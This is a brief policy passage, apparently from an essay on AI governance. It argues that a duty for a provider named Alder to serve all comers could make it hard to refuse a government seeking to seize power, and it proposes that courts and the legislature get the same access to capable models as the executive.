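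A government may itself try to seize power, and a full duty to serve all comers would make it hard for Alder to refuse it access. If lawmakers gave the executive a right to the most capable models, they would need to give courts and the legislature the same right, along with the money to use it.
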